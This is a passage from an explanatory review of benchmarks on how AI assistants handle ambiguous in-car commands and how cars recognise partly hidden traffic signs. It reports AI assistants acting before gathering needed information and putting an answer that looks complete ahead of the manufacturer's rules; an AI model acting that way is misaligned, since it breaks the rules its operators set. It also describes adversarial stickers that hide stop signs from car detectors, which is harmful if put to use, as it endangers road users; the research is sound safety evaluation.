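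On the project's website, Kirmayr and colleagues describe a case where the assistant could have resolved a vague command without asking the driver. The driver wants fresh air and asks the assistant to open the sunroof, but doesn't say how far. The assistant checks the roof's position and the weather, finds rain and −9°C, and gets the driver's confirmation. It then opens the roof all the way without checking the driver's stored preferences, which specify 50%. It lost no marks for its look-ups, so a guess of 50% would apparently have passed.

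The right answer is debatable here too. The instructions rank a stored preference above the situation, so opening the roof halfway counts as correct even in freezing rain. A driver who formed that preference in July might want the roof open only a crack in that weather. Dourish makes a similar complaint about designers who decide in advance what will be relevant.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

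Each model attempted every task three times. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, two scores follow for each task:

- every attempt succeeded: *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃
- at least one succeeded: 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)

The upper formula, averaged over all tasks, gives the consistent pass rate. The lower one shows how well a model can do at its best. A driver who asks for the same thing every morning cares more about the consistent rate.

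The table gives results for some of the models. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from the website, where the researchers added them later, and the rest come from the paper.

| Model | Ambiguous: one attempt | Ambiguous: all three | Ambiguous: at least one | Clear: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 68% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 42% | 70% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 38% | 66% | 67% |
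| GPT-5 | 46% | 36% | 68% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 32% | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24% | 12% | 28% | 36% |

No model reached 50% consistent success on the ambiguous commands. Every model in the table did much better when the command was clear.

GPT-5's percentages mean that it solved 18 of the 50 tasks every time, 16 sometimes and 16 never. If every task had the same 46% chance of success on each attempt, GPT-5 would have solved only about 10% of them all three times and about 84% at least once. Its failures are therefore partly random and partly systematic. Retrying might help with some of the 16 tasks it solved sometimes, but probably not with the 16 it never solved.

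Fifty tasks is also a small sample. If they represent a larger pool of similar commands, GPT-5's true consistent rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only two tasks. The table is much stronger evidence that ambiguous commands are hard for all of these models than it is for a ranking.

### Acting too early

Kirmayr and colleagues analysed failures on tasks that GPT-5 had solved in none, one or four out of five attempts. They attributed about 90% of the failures on ambiguous commands to premature action, meaning that GPT-5 acted before it had gathered the information it needed. In some of these cases it guessed, as with the fan, and in others it asked the driver before checking the information already available in the car. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 asks too rarely.

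The researchers think these failures happen because models put completing a request ahead of following the rules. As evidence, they note that GPT-5 checks the weather before opening the sunroof in some attempts but not in others. It can evidently follow the rule, so not knowing it isn't the whole problem. They suspect that training contributes, because it rewards an answer that looks complete more than an honest "not yet". That is plausible, but CAR-bench tests finished models, so it can't show what in their training caused the habit.

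Kirmayr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on ambiguous tasks with and without a reasoning step. With reasoning, it solved 52% of the tasks at least once, up from 34%. The share it solved consistently was 22% in both cases. Reasoning apparently helped the model find the right approach more often, but did not help it use that approach consistently, which matters most.

### A stricter rule than expected cost

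CAR-bench requires a question whenever two valid options remain, however unlikely one of them is and however minor a mistake would be. Under the break-even rule, asking is not worthwhile if a wrong fan level bothers the driver less than a question does, however uncertain the agent is. By that standard, GPT-5's choice was reasonable. It set the fan to the lowest level and announced, "Fan is on at level 1," so a real driver could have replied "higher".

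The simulated driver is instructed to let the assistant's wrong actions stand. Even if the assistant fixed a wrong setting itself, the scoring would still penalize it, because unexpected movements in the car could distract the driver. The benchmark therefore rules out acting first and correcting mistakes later, which is often the most efficient policy for a small, reversible action. Its scores measure how reliably an assistant follows a manufacturer's rule more than how often its behavior would cause harm.

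There is still a good case for the rule, because a manufacturer doesn't know how much each driver minds being asked a question, and an assistant is easier to learn if it treats the same command the same way every time. An assistant that guesses about fans may also guess about other controls. A Lynk & Co car crashed after its voice assistant misread a command about the lights.

### Newer models, with and without help

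In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the enlarged public set of 254 tasks, 56 of them ambiguous. GPT-5.5 handled 39.3% of the ambiguous tasks correctly in all three attempts, and GLM-5.2 handled 48.2%. GPT-5.2 had scored 42% on the earlier set. The comparison is rough because the tasks and reasoning settings differed, but there is no sign that newer models solved the problem by themselves.

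The researchers, most of them at Xiaomi, then gave the same models a "skill bank", a collection of short written lessons. A second model writes the lessons by comparing transcripts of successful and failed attempts and identifying what made the difference. At each turn, the assistant picks the lessons that seem relevant and adds them to its instructions, without any change to the underlying model.

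In one example, a simulated driver says that it is dark and asks for the headlights. Without the skill bank, GPT-5.5 switches on the low beams and reports success. In a run with the skill bank, the driver asks for "the beams", and GPT-5.5 first reads the state of the lights. The low beams are already on, so the driver probably means the high beams. GPT-5.5 tells the driver this, asks for confirmation and switches on the high beams only after the driver says yes. Checking the lights first left one likely option, which made the question short and easy to answer.

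With the skill bank, consistent success on ambiguous tasks rose to 94.6% for GPT-5.5 and 83.9% for GLM-5.2. But the researchers built the bank from attempts at the same tasks. They removed memorized answers and task-specific values, which makes direct copying less likely, but the lessons will still fit these tasks best.

A competition based on CAR-bench was a fairer test. IJCAI, an international AI conference, listed the competition for 2026. The organisers ran the entries on 30 hidden tasks, ten of each type. Three of the entries show how far written rules can help.

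Wu and colleagues entered their skill bank with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Policy as Code*, Matveev (2026) moved rules out of the instructions and into the tools. If a written policy requires the driver's consent before a window opens wide, the code that opens the window checks for that consent, whether or not the model applies the policy. The model still has to interpret the driver's command. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) left the tools unchanged and added a checking layer. Claude Opus 4.8 drafts each step, 25 automatic checks inspect the draft, and the model revises it before anything reaches the simulated car.

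| Entry (30 hidden tasks, all types) | Model | All three attempts | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Rules in the tools | gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Rules in the tools | GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Skill bank | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Checking layer | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.3% | 80.0% |

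The skill bank raised the number of consistently solved tasks from 15 to 21, a real gain on unseen tasks but a much smaller one than results on the public set suggested. The checking layer scored 3.3 points above the 50% baseline, a difference of one task. The baseline appears to be the GPT-5.6 Sol run, so the difference between the models may explain that lead.

Matveev's result with gpt-oss-120b is the most striking because the model was among the weakest in the original paper. His system handled 88% of the ambiguous commands consistently on the public test tasks, which he used during development. Kirmayr and colleagues had measured 12% for the same model without such a system. The improvement is probably so large because many of CAR-bench's ambiguities can be resolved from a default or the state of the car, which code can look up every time. The system would help less with commands that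 only the driver can clarify.

Matveev's entry also shows why consistency needs its own score. It succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, as did the runner-up among the entries limited to gpt-oss models, so the two systems would tie on average success rate. But Matveev's system solved 20 tasks at least once and 18 of them all three times, while the runner-up solved 23 at least once and only 15 all three times.

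Only some of an assistant's decisions can be turned into rules of this kind. On the ten hidden tasks with ambiguous commands, Bouchekir and colleagues got four right every time and eight at least once. On the ten impossible tasks, they got seven right every time and all ten at least once. They attribute the difference to what a program can verify. A program can check that the assistant asked a question and received a yes, but not whether it should have asked, because nothing in the transcript or the tool descriptions settles that. They leave that judgment to another language model, which also makes mistakes.

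Some of the failures that these systems prevent might not occur in a real car. Kirmayr and colleagues note that a production vehicle would normally have a separate layer of safety rules, whereas CAR-bench requires the assistant to enforce the policies itself. That layer could block high beams while the fog lights are on, but it would not help determine which window the driver meant.

### What an answer is worth

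CAR-bench records whether an assistant asked when it should have, but not how much the answer improved the outcome. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures this improvement for agents that write computer programs. The researchers collected 750 clear programming problems and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in three ways. One version omits the goal, one omits a technical requirement, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three senior software engineers reviewed the rewritten problems, and the team discarded or revised about 12% of them.

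In a separate comparison, GPT-4o wrote programs either from the incomplete instructions alone or after receiving the missing details. Its programs passed the tests 89% of the time with the details and 9% of the time without them. Without the details, the pass rate was lowest for instructions with vague terms, at 6.7%, compared with 9.8% for those missing a goal and 10.4% for those missing a requirement.

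The 80-point gap is large partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The reviewers' criteria required instructions that nobody could carry out without making assumptions, so a low score without clarification was almost guaranteed. GPT-4o also received the right details without having to ask for them, so an agent that has to find the right questions itself would gain less.

Li and colleagues tested that skill in eleven coding agents. All of them were instructed to clarify, so the results show how well an agent asks questions when told to, not whether it would ask on its own. The questions in the agents' first replies covered between 77% and 87% of the key points on average. Their results varied more over a longer conversation. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical requirements and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, but CodeLlama-70B recovered only 39%. Agents seem to find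 it easier to notice that information is missing than to keep asking until they have all of it.

### Too many questions

In the programming tasks, clarification raised the success rate by 0.8, so it was worthwhile as long as all the questions together bothered the user less than 0.8 times as much as a failed program would. Few users would object to a question or two for that improvement. Clarifying a fan command has a much smaller net benefit.

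ClarEval also penalises slow questioning. A detail counts in full if the agent obtains it in the first round, as 0.63 in the second, and as 0.5 in the third. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder each recovered about 64% of the missing requirements, but Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 rounds on average to get each one and scored 0.37 overall, while Qwen3-Coder took 1.6 rounds and scored 0.46.

The average number of rounds can mislead on its own because it counts only the details the agent recovered. Aider-GPT5 averaged 1.6 rounds but recovered just 40% of the requirements. An agent that asked one easy question and then stopped would have an even lower average. The discount corrects for this, but its exact size is a choice borrowed from scoring search results, where a relevant result counts for less the further down the list it appears. It isn't based on measurements of how much users mind being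 asked.

GPT5-Coder saved time by putting several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then ask about the sorting order. The single message is clearly better on a screen but may not be in a car, where a driver would have to remember three spoken questions while watching the road. The headlight example suggests that a spoken system would do better to look up everything it can and then ask one yes-or-no question.

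Look-ups also take time, since an extra look-up can mean an extra model call. In the original CAR-bench runs on clear commands, each call took 22.7 seconds with GPT-5 and 5.3 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4. With the skill bank, the median time per hidden task rose from 21.2 to 25.9 seconds. The checking layer took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline, and used more than four times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

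Consistency does not have to slow an agent down, however. Matveev's model writes a short program that can make several look-ups in a row without calling the model again. With gpt-oss-120b, his median time per hidden task was 3.1 seconds, compared with 5.0 for the baseline on the same model. The slow part of gathering context was apparently the repeated thinking between look-ups.

None of these experiments weighs unnecessary questions against wrong actions. CAR-bench counts a question as a failure if the car's data could have answered it, just as it does a wrong action. ClarEval gives less credit for late answers, but it doesn't penalize an agent for irritating the user with a pointless question in the first round. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant asks too much still has to decide how much harm each kind of error does.

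### What a simulated driver leaves out

Simulated users are unusually cooperative. The driver in CAR-bench has a clear goal, follows its script and supplies each detail when the assistant asks for it. It never gets annoyed, changes its mind or switches the assistant off. ClarEval's user is a fixed table that pairs expected questions with prepared answers. Busy or annoyed people may give a useless reply or none, so an assistant that does well in these tests by asking questions could do worse with them.

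Kirmayr and colleagues found no significant differences between simulated drivers of different ages, speaking styles and technical knowledge. This is mildly reassuring about the effect of wording, but it provides little evidence about the effect of patience, because the same language model played every driver and followed the same rules of conversation.

The simulated driver also makes mistakes. When the researchers examined GPT-5's failures, they found such errors in 7 of the 250 attempts at ambiguous tasks. For four of the 50 tasks, these errors were the only reason GPT-5 did not succeed in all five attempts. This lowered its five-attempt score by eight percentage points, so the consistent rates probably understate what the models can do, though not by enough to explain the whole gap between clear and ambiguous commands.

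The designers decide how many commands are ambiguous, so the failure rates also don't measure how often agents fail per command in everyday use. About one task in five is ambiguous in the public CAR-bench set, one in three in the hidden set, and every task in ClarEval. In single attempts, GPT-5 failed 54% of the ambiguous tasks and 24% of the clear ones. At those rates, ambiguous commands would account for about 36% of a driver's failed commands if a fifth of all commands were ambiguous, but only about 4% if one in fifty were.

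*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) counts failures across whole conversations in two sets. Unresolved ambiguity accounted for 9.3% of 21,260 failures in the first set and 6.1% of 12,035 in the second. Missed constraints were much more common, at 28% and 33% of failures. Although ambiguity's share of failures was fairly similar in the two sets, it occurred in 51% of conversations in the first and only 12% in the second, so how often a user would encounter it depends heavily on which conversations the researchers count.

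Finally, CAR-bench tests voice assistants using only text, so a microphone can't lose the word "minutes", and the assistant can't mishear the answer to its question, a risk that can make asking pointless. The simulated car also has only one person in it. Kirmayr and colleagues list conversations with several users among the things they left out, so the assistant never has to decide whether "turn that off" came from the driver or from a child in the back seat talking to a sibling.

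## Experiments with partly hidden traffic signs

A partly hidden sign is easier to test than an ambiguous command because the sign has one correct meaning and researchers can control how much of it is covered. They have run such tests with photographs, a language model that accepts images, and cars sold to the public.

### Training on clear signs, testing on covered ones

In *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) had volunteers photograph signs in city streets, some in full view and some partly hidden. They collected 5,746 images of 26 kinds of sign. In one experiment, they trained YOLO11x, a standard detector, on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. Its accuracy was 95% on fully visible signs and 64% on partly hidden ones, and it did worst when more than 50–60% of the sign was hidden.

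The error rates of 5% and 36% match the miss rates in the earlier calculation of how likely a sign is to be present when the detector reports none. The match is loose because an error here can also mean that the network named the wrong sign.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They pasted squares, stripes and other shapes over pictures of clear signs and trained on those, which gave 55–82% accuracy on photographs of signs partly hidden by real objects. Training on real photographs of both clear and partly hidden signs worked much better. A network they designed reached 96%, and VGG16, an existing network they retrained, reached 99%.

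Real examples of hidden signs probably help, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The 64% and 99% scores come from different networks, and accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers retrained a network. Retraining only the last layer of two other existing networks gave about 51% accuracy, while retraining every layer gave the best results. The paper, a small preprint, also doesn't describe the images behind the 99% score. If volunteers photographed the same sign several times, and those pictures ended up in both the training and test sets, the score would be too high.

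Only 12 of the 26 kinds of sign had enough photographs to use. The 12 include "give way" but not "stop". A stop sign's eight-sided outline might make it easier to recognise behind a branch than a round speed limit sign, but this is a guess.

Dineley, Natalia and Sudirman (2024) had more success with artificial cover in *Data Augmentation for Occlusion-Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning*. They trained four networks on 11 German speed-limit signs with random parts blocked out. One network's accuracy rose by 17% on signs that were 61–70% hidden and fell by 2% on signs that were 1–10% hidden.

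The two results may not conflict. Dineley and colleagues grouped their results into narrow ranges by how much of the sign was covered, which suggests that they covered the test signs artificially too. A network that has learned to recognize signs behind pasted shapes should do well on more pasted shapes, but it may do worse on leaves, which have ragged edges, cast shadows and let parts of the sign show through.

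The small loss on nearly clear signs also matters, because cars encounter far more of them than heavily hidden ones. If both figures are percentage points and every sign is either nearly clear or heavily hidden, the training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one sign in ten were heavily hidden. The training could still be worthwhile on roads where missing a sign is especially dangerous.

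### Good descriptions of signs that are barely visible

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts text and images. They covered each of 30 British road signs with an opaque rectangle that left between 10% and 80% of the sign visible, and also kept an uncovered version. The rectangle was either placed at random or extended up from the bottom edge. Four systems built on GPT-4o described every image three times, for a total of 4,680 answers.

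GPT-4o also served as two judges, which could both see a correct description that the researchers had written. One judge scored each answer for quality from 0 to 10. The other, stricter judge decided only whether the answer meant the same as the correct description. The table shows how often the strict judge rejected an answer that had scored above 7.

| Share of sign visible | Answers scoring above 7 | Share of these that the strict judge rejected |
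|---|---|---|
| 100% | 217 of 360 | 21.7% |
| 50% | 205 of 720 | 27.3% |
| 30% | 54 of 720 | 63.0% |
| 20% | 66 of 720 | 54.5% |
| 10% | 37 of 720 | 54.1% |

High scores became rare, as they should, once most of the sign was hidden. But the strict judge rejected more than half of the few answers that still scored well.

A plausible wrong answer is dangerous because it removes the reason for caution. If a detector reports nothing and the car's sensors register a blocked view, the car can slow down in case there is a sign. If the sign reader instead gives a sensible description of the wrong rule, the planner has no indication that information is missing. In one of Noe and colleagues' examples, the correct description is an instruction to slow to a speed at which drivers can stop immediately, but the system's answer is a warning to reduce speed and proceed with caution. A car following that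 answer would slow down, but perhaps not enough.

The answers were scored by a judge that had the correct description, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-4o was confident in its wrong answers. The true share of wrong answers is also probably lower than 54–63%, because the first author marked 49 answers by hand and accepted 17 that the strict judge had rejected, but rejected none that the judge had accepted. OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

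The position of the cover mattered as well as its size. Scores fell more gradually when the rectangle rose from the bottom than when it was placed at random, because the text and symbols that identify many signs are near the top. On a no-stopping sign, the hours "8–20" stayed readable until only about 30% of the sign was visible. A randomly placed rectangle could hide them while covering much less of the sign.

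The weakest of the four systems split the work among three "specialists", one for the image, one for text and symbols, and one to combine their reports. It averaged 3.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for a single model doing all the work. Information may have been lost between the specialists, as it was between the detector and the planner in the stop-sign example, but Noe and colleagues did not test that explanation.

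### Seventeen cars on a campus road

Many ordinary cars detect traffic signs and display them to the driver. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues borrowed 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them built in 2020, and drove them past four speed limit signs and three no-overtaking signs on a university campus in Zagreb. They altered the signs with paper and graffiti, drove each car past each version once, and noted what appeared on the display.

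| Change to the sign | Correct | Nothing displayed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Red border covered in black | 59% | 36% | 5% |
| Small change to the symbol, first version | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| Small change to the symbol, second version | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| Half the sign covered in black | 0.3% | 98–100% | 0–2% |

The 0.3% is one correct reading in 357 attempts. The 73% for unaltered signs understates how well the cars read signs, because some of them don't display overtaking signs at all. For speed limits alone, the cars were right 58 times out of 68 and wrong six times, for instance by reading 90 as 30, even though the signs were new and clean and the sun was out.

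Covering half the sign mostly led the cars to display nothing, whereas small changes often led them to display the wrong sign. In the first version with small changes, 32 of the 68 speed-limit readings were wrong and only 18 were right. A human driver might have made some of these errors too, since the researchers placed one strip of paper so that a 60 looked like an 80. Still, a car that copes well with a missing reading could do badly when a twig closes the gap in a digit.

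These cars are now old, and a sheet of black paper is a harsher test than a few leaves. More recent cars appear to be better at recognising unaltered signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, and each recognised every unaltered sign of the types it supported, though in only three passes per sign type, in sunshine, at 5 mph. Two of the four displayed only speed limits and could not recognise even unobstructed stop signs.

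### Cars that remember a sign

The trackers described earlier drop an object within about a second of last detecting it, which is too soon when a branch hides a stop sign. Wang and colleagues found that some cars on sale store signs for much longer. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

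Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds in every trial. They stored its type and position, and cleared it only when they passed that position. A speed limit appeared on the display at that moment, because it applies from the sign onwards. The fourth car recognises only stop signs, and it forgot them within 20 seconds in every trial. Only one of the four cars could both recognise a stop sign and remember it.

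With this kind of memory, a single successful detection is enough. Suppose the detector misses a partly hidden sign 36% of the time and tries four times. If the attempts were independent, all four would fail only 0.36⁴ of the time, or about 1.7%. If the view never changes, the failure rate stays at 36%. When a real car approaches a sign, the rate falls somewhere in between. Repeated attempts help most when the car's movement brings the sign out from behind the branch, even for a second.

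Memory also preserves false detections. If the detector wrongly reports a stop sign in 1% of looks, and those errors are independent, 40 looks produce at least one false sign about 33% of the time. A car without memory might display the false sign only for an instant, whereas a car with memory would keep it until the car passed the spot. A designer who adds memory therefore has reason to require stronger evidence before storing a sign, which removes some of the benefit of memory.

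A remembered sign can also go out of date. In Wang and colleagues' test, three of the cars kept the sign in memory after it had actually gone. Drivers want this when a van pulls in front of a permanent sign. It could be a nuisance when a road worker's hand-held sign switches between "stop" and "slow", although the researchers did not test that case. Memory also doesn't help when a sign is hidden for the whole approach.

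Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands. Their tests do show that some commercial cars use long memory, though perhaps not how common it is.

### Adding laser pulses and better tracking

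A second sensor can find a sign that the camera misses. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar. The system makes use of the coating on road signs, which reflects light back towards its source so that drivers can see the signs in their headlights. Lidar emits its own light, so the front of a sign returns an unusually strong pulse. The back returns a weak one, which helps the software tell which way the sign faces.

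The system works roughly like this:

1. It gathers laser points from several moments and uses the car's own movement to line them up.
2. It projects the points onto the camera image to make two maps, one of distance and one of the strength of the returning light.
3. A neural network combines the maps with the image, using bright returns to guide where it looks for signs.
4. A tracker links the detections from frame to frame.
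5. Further classifiers grade how much of each sign something is hiding, whether the sign is readable, and whether it applies to the car's route.

Adding lidar to the camera improved detection modestly. Average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding signs and penalises false detections, rose from 0.62 with the camera alone to 0.65 with both sensors. For signs that look small in the image, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51. A sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels, so extra information helps.

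Lidar helps much less when a branch hides the sign. Laser pulses and the light that reaches the camera both travel in straight lines, so if the two sensors sit close together, a branch that blocks one will usually block most of the other's view. Ruan, Cui and colleagues, in *A Review of Occluded Objects Detection in Real Complex Scenarios*, note that lidar returns only part of an occluded object. A bright return from a visible corner may let the car detect that a sign is there, but it won't recover the words under the leaves.

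Traffic signs are hard to track from a moving car because a sign's image drifts towards the edge of the frame and grows, slowly at first and then very fast as the car gets close. Trackers that assume steady motion lose the sign. Lazar and colleagues measured this on difficult scenes with frequent occlusions, where the detector found 73% of the signs from single frames. Adding either of two existing trackers reduced that to 68% or 69%, although it also removed some false detections. Their own tracker, which allows for acceleration and changes in acceleration, found 74%.

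That is one percentage point better than using no tracker, and there were also fewer false detections. Part of the improvement came from filling the gap between two detections of the same sign. This normally requires the later detection, so it helps someone labelling recorded video more than it helps a car that has to brake before the sign reappears.

### Grading how much is hidden

Grading how hidden a sign is could be the most useful part for a cautious planner, because a car that detects no sign should respond differently depending on whether its view is blocked. The classifier assigns each sign to one of five levels, from 0% to 100% hidden in steps of 25. It identifies 92% of partly hidden signs as hidden to some degree, but it is much worse at choosing the exact level. Of the signs that human labellers marked as 75% hidden, it put only 36% at that level. Lazar and colleagues point out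 that the labels are subjective. The difference between 75% and 100% hidden probably matters little for most driving decisions.

The larger problem is that the classifier only examines small images cut out around signs that the detector has already found and tracked. It can warn the planner that a known sign is hard to read, but it can't flag a sign that the detector missed. To account for missed signs, the car needs to rate how clearly it can see the places where a sign might stand, such as the corner of a junction.

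### Whether hidden signs count in the 0.49%

Lazar and colleagues' main result is a miss ratio of 0.49%, measured on 221,068 driving sequences from more than 60 countries. The ratio is the number of undetected signs divided by the number that human labellers marked, so at face value the system misses about one sign in 200.

The paper is inconsistent about whether its evaluation includes heavily hidden signs. Its description of the occlusion grades says that filtering out signs with badly obscured features keeps the detection benchmarks from counting the effects of poor visibility as detector errors. But its presentation of the results says that the evaluation covers all objects up to 200 metres away "without any filtering". The paper breaks the miss ratio down by time of day, type of road and weather, but not by how much of the sign was hidden, so it doesn't settle the question. The 0.49%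 therefore shouldn't be quoted as a miss rate for hidden signs.

There are other reasons for caution. The calculation leaves out signs that neither the system nor the labellers could see, and it counts a sign that the system finds but misreads as a success. It also appears to count a sign as found if the system detects it at any point in the sequence, which would explain why the ratio is so much lower than the 26% of signs that the tracker missed in the difficult scenes. A stop sign first detected at 10 metres would then count as a success, although the car in the earlier example needs 19 metres to stop.

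The breakdown does support the value of repeated looks. The system missed 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on highways, and Lazar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to speed, since a slower car sees each sign in more frames. They give the same reason for why the system missed fewer signs in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). Drivers slow down in snow, and the extra frames apparently more than make up for the worse view. This fits the theoretical case for slowing down to look again, but the comparison doesn't adjust for drivers choosing different roads in snow.

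### What a map can and cannot recover

A map is the only remedy that doesn't need a line of sight to the sign. According to *Vehicle in the Loop Testing of Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (2024), modern cars can take the speed limit from satellite positioning, cameras or both. Babić and colleagues also mention digital maps that contain signs, mainly speed limits. Maps probably didn't help the cars on the campus road in Zagreb, because the researchers had put up the signs for the test. On a public road, some of the cars might have displayed the right limit even with the sign half covered.

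A map would raise the prior in the earlier calculation. Suppose it makes a stop sign 95% likely at a junction. With the earlier miss rates, if the detector reports nothing, that probability falls to about 87% when the view is blocked and 49% when it is clear. The car should stop in both cases, but in the second there is a fair chance that the map is out of date.

A map lacks temporary signs. It also fails when a sign has moved since the last survey or when the car is wrong about which road it is on, since a parallel service road a few metres away may have a different limit. In these cases the map can give the wrong limit with high confidence, and the camera cannot correct it if the sign is hidden.

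Maps also help a car work out which signs apply to it. Lazar and colleagues used the layout of the lanes to judge whether a sign was relevant. Their better rule required the sign to be within five metres of a lane and inside an outline drawn around the lanes. It recognised 89% of the relevant signs, but 36% of the signs it marked as relevant did not apply to the car. Such mistakes are the wrong-lane error described earlier, which can happen even when the sign is fully visible.

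A sign hidden from one car may be visible to another vehicle, such as a truck with a camera high enough to see over a hedge. Ruan and colleagues review systems that let cars and roadside equipment share what they detect, mostly to find hidden vehicles. These systems need expensive equipment in many vehicles and along the road, and repeated messages can crowd out important ones. Attackers could also exploit them. For now, a car with no other equipped car nearby would gain nothing from them.

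### When the camera itself is dirty

Mud on a camera can hide part of every scene until someone wipes it off, while a branch hides only one sign at one junction. None of the experiments above dirtied a lens on purpose. The closest result is Lazar and colleagues' breakdown by weather, in which their system missed 0.72% of signs in fog, more than in any other weather. Fog reduces the camera's range and contrast, and its droplets scatter the laser pulses, so it weakens both sensors at once and removes much of the advantage of having two.

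A miss ratio of 0.72% is still very low, but it is again unclear which signs count. The ratio also doesn't measure how far away the system first detected them, which matters most in fog and in the poor visibility that federal investigators have examined in crashes.

The remedies should work differently for a speck of mud and a film of dirt. A speck covers the same few pixels in every frame, while the image of a sign moves across the frame as the car approaches, so the sign may come out from behind the speck and become visible in frames that the tracker or the sign memory can use. A film over the whole lens blurs every frame, so waiting doesn't help. Lidar could help if it has a separate, clean window, but it would provide the sign's shape and position rather than its words. The dirt wouldn't affect the map.

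These differences follow from the geometry but still need testing. A useful experiment would apply measured amounts of dirt to a real camera and record how late the car detects each sign and whether it detects the dirt on its camera.

### Stickers made to deceive

Much of the research on altered signs concerns attacks, in which someone designs a sticker to make software miss a sign or detect one that isn't there. The results may not show what a branch would do, because a sticker's design can affect the software in addition to covering part of the sign. *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that separates the effect of the design from the effect of covering the sign.

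Researchers placed a printed stop sign in front of a model car's camera and covered part of it with either a specially designed image or a plain black or white square. At 30 centimetres, the detector's confidence in the bare sign was 0.78. The largest designed images reduced it to between 0.42 and 0.46, and plain squares of the same size reduced it to 0.51 and 0.55. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the sign, regardless of what the cover showed. At 60 centimetres, the plain black square lowered the detector's confidence more than any of the designed images did.

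The experiment used one detector and one stationary sign, and the detector's confidence in the uncovered sign ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on distance, so small differences mean little. The experiment does show why a test of deceptive stickers needs a plain square for comparison. Without one, researchers may credit a sticker's pattern with an effect that an ordinary obstruction, such as a dead leaf, could have had.

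Wang and colleagues tested their four cars against three published methods of hiding signs. They tried 30 combinations of method, car, sign type and the model used to design the sticker, three times each. The sticker never worked in 28 of the combinations, but in the other two it hid the stop sign from the same car every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for stickers tested on research models other than the ones used to design them.

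The researchers suggest that sign memory may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate, since a sticker has to fool the detector at every moment until the car has passed. Their results only partly support this. The car that forgot stop signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks, while the car that fell for two of them had a long memory, so differences between the detectors must matter as well.

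The point about timing also applies to natural obstacles, but the effect depends on whether they are attached to the sign. A branch hanging some metres in front of a sign covers different parts of it as the car approaches, so the detector has a better chance of recognising the sign at least once than it does with a sticker, which covers the same part from every angle. Snow stuck to the face of a sign, or ivy growing on it, behaves more like a sticker.

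Simply covering part of a sign was also far more effective in Zagreb than the stickers were in Wang and colleagues' tests. Half a sheet of black paper kept nearly every car from recognizing the sign, and using it required no knowledge of the software. The comparison is rough, because the Zagreb tests used older cars and different types of sign, and the paper covered more of the sign than the stickers did. But it suggests that a car's resistance to published attacks is little help to a buyer in judging how well it will recognize a sign partly hidden by an overgrown hedge.

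The two problems also need different statistics. Where branches grow doesn't depend on any car's software, so an average failure rate over many signs and cars is a fair measure of the danger from branches. An attacker can buy the same model of car, try stickers until one works and put it on a sign at a busy junction. The 28 failures hardly matter to the attacker, because the two successes worked every time.

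## Simulations of driving past a blocked view

A car's map can include a stop sign hidden by a branch, but it can't show whether a child is behind a parked van. The child might step out, so the car has to choose a safe speed before it can see behind the van. Researchers study such encounters mainly in simulation because testing a planner with real children would be dangerous.

An occlusion-aware planner classifies each part of the road as occupied, empty or unknown. It traces straight lines outward from its sensors and marks any part of the road behind an obstacle as unknown. Papais et al. built a system that keeps a record of road users the car's sensors detected earlier, but this doesn't help if a child behind a van was never in view.

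### Safe speed from stopping distance

A car at speed *v* covers *vt* metres during its reaction time *t*. If it then brakes at a steady rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is therefore

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

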